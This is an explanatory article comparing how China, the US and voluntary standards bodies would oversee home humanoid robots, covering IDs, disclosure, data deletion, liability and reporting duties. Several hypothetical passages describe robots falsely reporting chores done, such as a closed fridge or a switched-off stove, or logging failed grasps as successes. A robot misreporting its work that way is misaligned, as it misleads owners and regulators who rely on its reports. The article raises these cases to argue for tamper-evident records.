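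The nine include standards for electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) also lists chargers, sensitive data, the management of robots and "sistemas de registro". The Spanish phrase could mean systems that record what a robot does, which would bring China close to requiring a flight recorder in robots. It could also mean systems for registering robots, which would only establish which robots exist, something China has already started doing.

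Published accounts of the nine draft standards mention no remote supervision, and the only off switch they describe is for the robot's "emotional mode". That switch presumably would not stop the robot from moving. An emergency stop would naturally belong in the mechanical safety standard.

The science ministry has been more explicit about stopping robots. Its ethics guidelines for research and development, issued on 30 November, call for human oversight and for ways to intervene manually and transfer control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's actions. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) does not mention a penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

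### What the ethics standard would add to oversight

The fullest account of the proposed ethics standard is *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report by 周 and 张 (2026) for the state news agency. Much of the standard concerns attachment to robots. Robots would not be allowed to encourage emotional dependence, and a user would have to confirm any intimate physical contact. Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, quotes the ministry's worry about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds". Several other requirements would affect what an overseer can find out.

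Every robot would need a unique code that nobody can alter. A committee under MIIT introduced such codes in May 2026 and had already assigned them to more than 28,000 robots, as reported in Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026). People's Daily Online's *人型ロボットに「統一ID」が導入* (2026) gives the structure of the 29 characters:

| Part of the code | Characters | What it identifies |
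|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | Where the robot was made |
| Company | 4 | Who made it |
| Model | 6 | The type of robot |
| Serial number | 17 | The individual robot |

Someone hurt by a robot could use the code to find its maker, and a regulator could use it to trace a faulty batch. But the code has no field for the software version, which may matter more than the model if an update caused the accident.

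Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026), a Vietnamese report, goes further, stating that engineers could use the code to retrieve a robot's entire operating log after an accident, and that makers could monitor joint wear and battery condition in real time. The 29-character code is too short to hold a log, so the data would have to be in a database, and making the code permanent wouldn't stop anyone from editing the database entries. If the database received live data from homes, it would also create the privacy problem that Mayoral-Vilches found in Unitree's G1, and would give one more organisation access to the data.

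The robot would also have to disclose that it is a robot. Zhou and Zhang describe continuous notices from when it is switched on, whereas Eastern Eye (2026) describes a notice at every start and periodic reminders. Such notices are useful for the lifelike companions that UBTech, a Chinese maker, unveiled in June, which have silicone skin and more than 20 emotional expressions. They would do little for someone living with a NEO, who can see that it is a robot but may not know that an employee is steering it and looking through its cameras. A notice that a remote person is connected would be more informative.

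The privacy requirements include informed consent, encrypted biometric data and automatic protection in private situations. A robot that uses its camera to recognise that someone is undressing must first capture an image of them, so the protection would depend on what happens to that image.

Makers would also have to delete data within set time limits and erase everything irreversibly when a robot is scrapped. That protects a household whose old robot ends up with a stranger, but it could destroy evidence. In Benavides v. Tesla, the crucial file came from a wrecked car's computer. If a robot broke someone's arm and its owner scrapped it a week later, a maker following the deletion rule might erase the only record.

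The standard would divide responsibilities among those who develop, make, operate, regulate and recycle robots. The summaries do not specify whether a private owner counts as an operator. If owners do not count, China would leave households with no duty to watch their robots, much as the EU does.

Unitree is helping to draft the standard with UBTech and another maker, AgiBot, according to ABC Color. Its engineers know what a robot can record and delete. But the company also has an interest in how strict the data rules are, and seven days gives people outside the industry little time to object.

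### The Chinese standards already in place

The proposal is part of a much larger program. MIIT set up a standards committee for humanoids in December 2025, and one of its members, Jiang Lei, promised common safety and ethics baselines in Global Times' *China’s MIIT sets up standardization committee for humanoid robots* (2025). On 28 February 2026 the committee released a six-part framework, with one part on safety and ethics. More than 120 organisations contributed, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). The framework organises future standards and does not itself set rules for how a robot must behave. In August the ministry proposed at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

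The first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027. They are "recommended", as Anhui News' *Anhui Takes an Active Part in Developing China's First National Standards* (2026) notes, so they don't bind makers in the way the nine new ones would. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026) gives some of the numbers:

- a suggested top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people
- at least 200 updates a second on the state of the robot's own body
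- success in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, and 85% for objects that bend or break easily

The newspaper calls the speed limit a "safety red line", which is a strong term for a suggestion.

The grasping figure shows why robots that meet performance standards still need to be checked. A robot could meet the standard with an independent 90% chance of success on each grasp. If it had to pick up five cups, it would still fail at least once about 41% of the time. The figure also doesn't measure whether the robot would tell its owner about a failure.

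One of the six covers simulated testing, so that different makers' robots face the same scenes under the same rules. That should make their results easier to compare, provided someone audits the scoring programs for errors like those Song and colleagues found.

### Who answers for a home robot in the United States

An American maker of home robots generally needs federal authorisation for a robot's radio equipment, but no agency has to approve how the robot moves around people. Four kinds of general law apply instead.

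| Law | Who can use it | What usually sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | An injured person, including a guest | Injury or damage |
| Consumer Product Safety Act | The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Signs of a dangerous defect |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A misleading claim or unfair practice |
| State privacy law | State officials and, in some cases, individuals | Collection or use of personal data |

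Product liability is mostly state law. An injured person can argue that the maker built the robot badly, designed it badly or failed to warn about a danger. In many states, a design claim requires evidence that a safer design was feasible. For example, the widow of a man killed in a kitchen fire might argue that the robot should have checked the stove with a temperature sensor before reporting that it was off. If a remote employee injured someone by steering the robot carelessly, the employer would normally be liable, even if the robot worked perfectly.

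A lawsuit can also produce evidence, because each side has to hand over relevant records before trial, but this doesn't help if the data no longer exists. When a company loses electronic records it should have kept, a federal court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable only if the company intended to deprive the other side of them. The European presumption of a defect doesn't require that intent.

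The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is the federal agency for household products. Makers, importers and sellers must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. For a home robot, that information may come from telemetry. If telemetry shows 40 robots dropping hot pans in a month, the maker may have to report the problem even if nobody was burned.

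But the maker interprets its own data first. If the robots log those drops as successful placements, nothing may prompt a report. The duty also covers hazards rather than individual incidents, so the CPSC does not get the crash-by-crash reports that the federal vehicle regulator requires for automated cars. Federal law restricts what the agency can publish about a named company's product, and the public often learns of a problem only when the product is recalled. Owners can file reports in the agency's public database, SaferProducts.gov, which is one of the few sources a robot's maker does not control.

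The FTC can act before anyone is hurt. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, so an advertisement showing a robot folding laundry "by itself" could be deceptive if a hidden person was controlling it. Privacy promises can be deceptive too. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors view customers' private videos, and Ring settled. The case is a close precedent for a robot whose maker promises to blur people or to connect only with permission. But the FTC must first learn that the promise is false, and an owner usually can't see what a remote employee sees.

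Privacy rights in the United States vary by state. California lets residents find out what personal data larger companies hold about them and have it deleted. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and lets people sue over violations, which could help a guest whom a robot identifies without asking. Neither law was written for investigating accidents, and neither guarantees access to a robot's joint positions or a record of its decisions.

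### Voluntary safety standards

Independent bodies have written safety standards that makers can choose to follow. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that support or carry people. It deals with hazards such as collisions, instability and unsafe autonomous actions, and with ways of stopping the robot. UL 3300, from the American standards organisation UL, covers service, education and entertainment robots in homes and businesses. It deals with risks such as fire, electric shock and moving parts.

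A humanoid that balances on two legs may fall if someone cuts its power, a problem these standards did not originally focus on. The draft ISO 25785-1 addresses robots that need active control to stay upright, but it is for industrial workplaces. A factory can keep people out of the area where a robot might fall, which is hardly possible in a kitchen with a toddler.

All three are product standards, so they cover the machine and the instructions that come with it. They can specify a stop button or a warning signal, but they can't oblige anyone in a private home to watch for the signal. A safety certificate also doesn't show that the robot is right when it reports that it has finished a chore. A buyer who sees a certificate should ask which standard it refers to, and whether an outside laboratory tested the whole robot or only its battery and electronics.

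Voluntary standards can still matter in court. A maker can cite compliance as evidence that its design was reasonable, and an injured person can cite a standard the maker ignored, though neither usually decides the case. In the Benavides appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued against any duty to add "non-standard" safety features. If courts accepted that argument, the committees that write standards would have far more influence over what makers owe the public.

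### Rules before sale or liability afterwards

The argument for relying on liability is that nobody yet knows how home humanoids will hurt people. A standard drafted in 2027 may address the wrong dangers by 2029, while a court can consider whatever actually happened. Makers know their robots best, and the prospect of a large verdict gives them a reason to fix dangers that no regulator has thought of. Early standards can also favour the companies that help write them. E Lei, who is responsible for standards at a Beijing robotics centre that led the drafting of one of the six standards, told Beijing Daily that the figures are minimum requirements and leave makers free to choose their technology. Even minimum requirements can exclude an unusual design, such as a robot that is safe because it moves very slowly.

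Liability works badly when each loss is small. Suppose a fault in a company's software makes its robots report that they have closed the fridge when they haven't, and each owner loses $40 of food a year. Across 100,000 homes that is $4 million, but no owner would hire a lawyer over $40. Owners could sue as a group, unless the terms of sale require individual arbitration, as many American consumer contracts do. Liability is also a weak threat to a start-up that would go bankrupt before paying a large award. And people can't sue over something they never discover, such as an employee watching them through a robot's camera.

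A more basic problem is that liability depends on evidence, and if the robot kept no log, a lawsuit can't produce one afterward. This is the best argument for setting some rules before sale, even for someone who would leave most design decisions to makers and courts. Rules could require a short, tamper-evident record of movements and commands, a visible signal while someone is connected remotely, and an automatic hold on deletion after an injury, without dictating how the robot does its physical tasks.

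Published summaries of China's proposal give more detail about identifying a robot than about recording what it did. The United States could make some progress without a new statute if UL or ISO added such a record to a voluntary standard. A maker could still leave the record out, but if an accident led to a jury trial, its lawyers would have to explain why.
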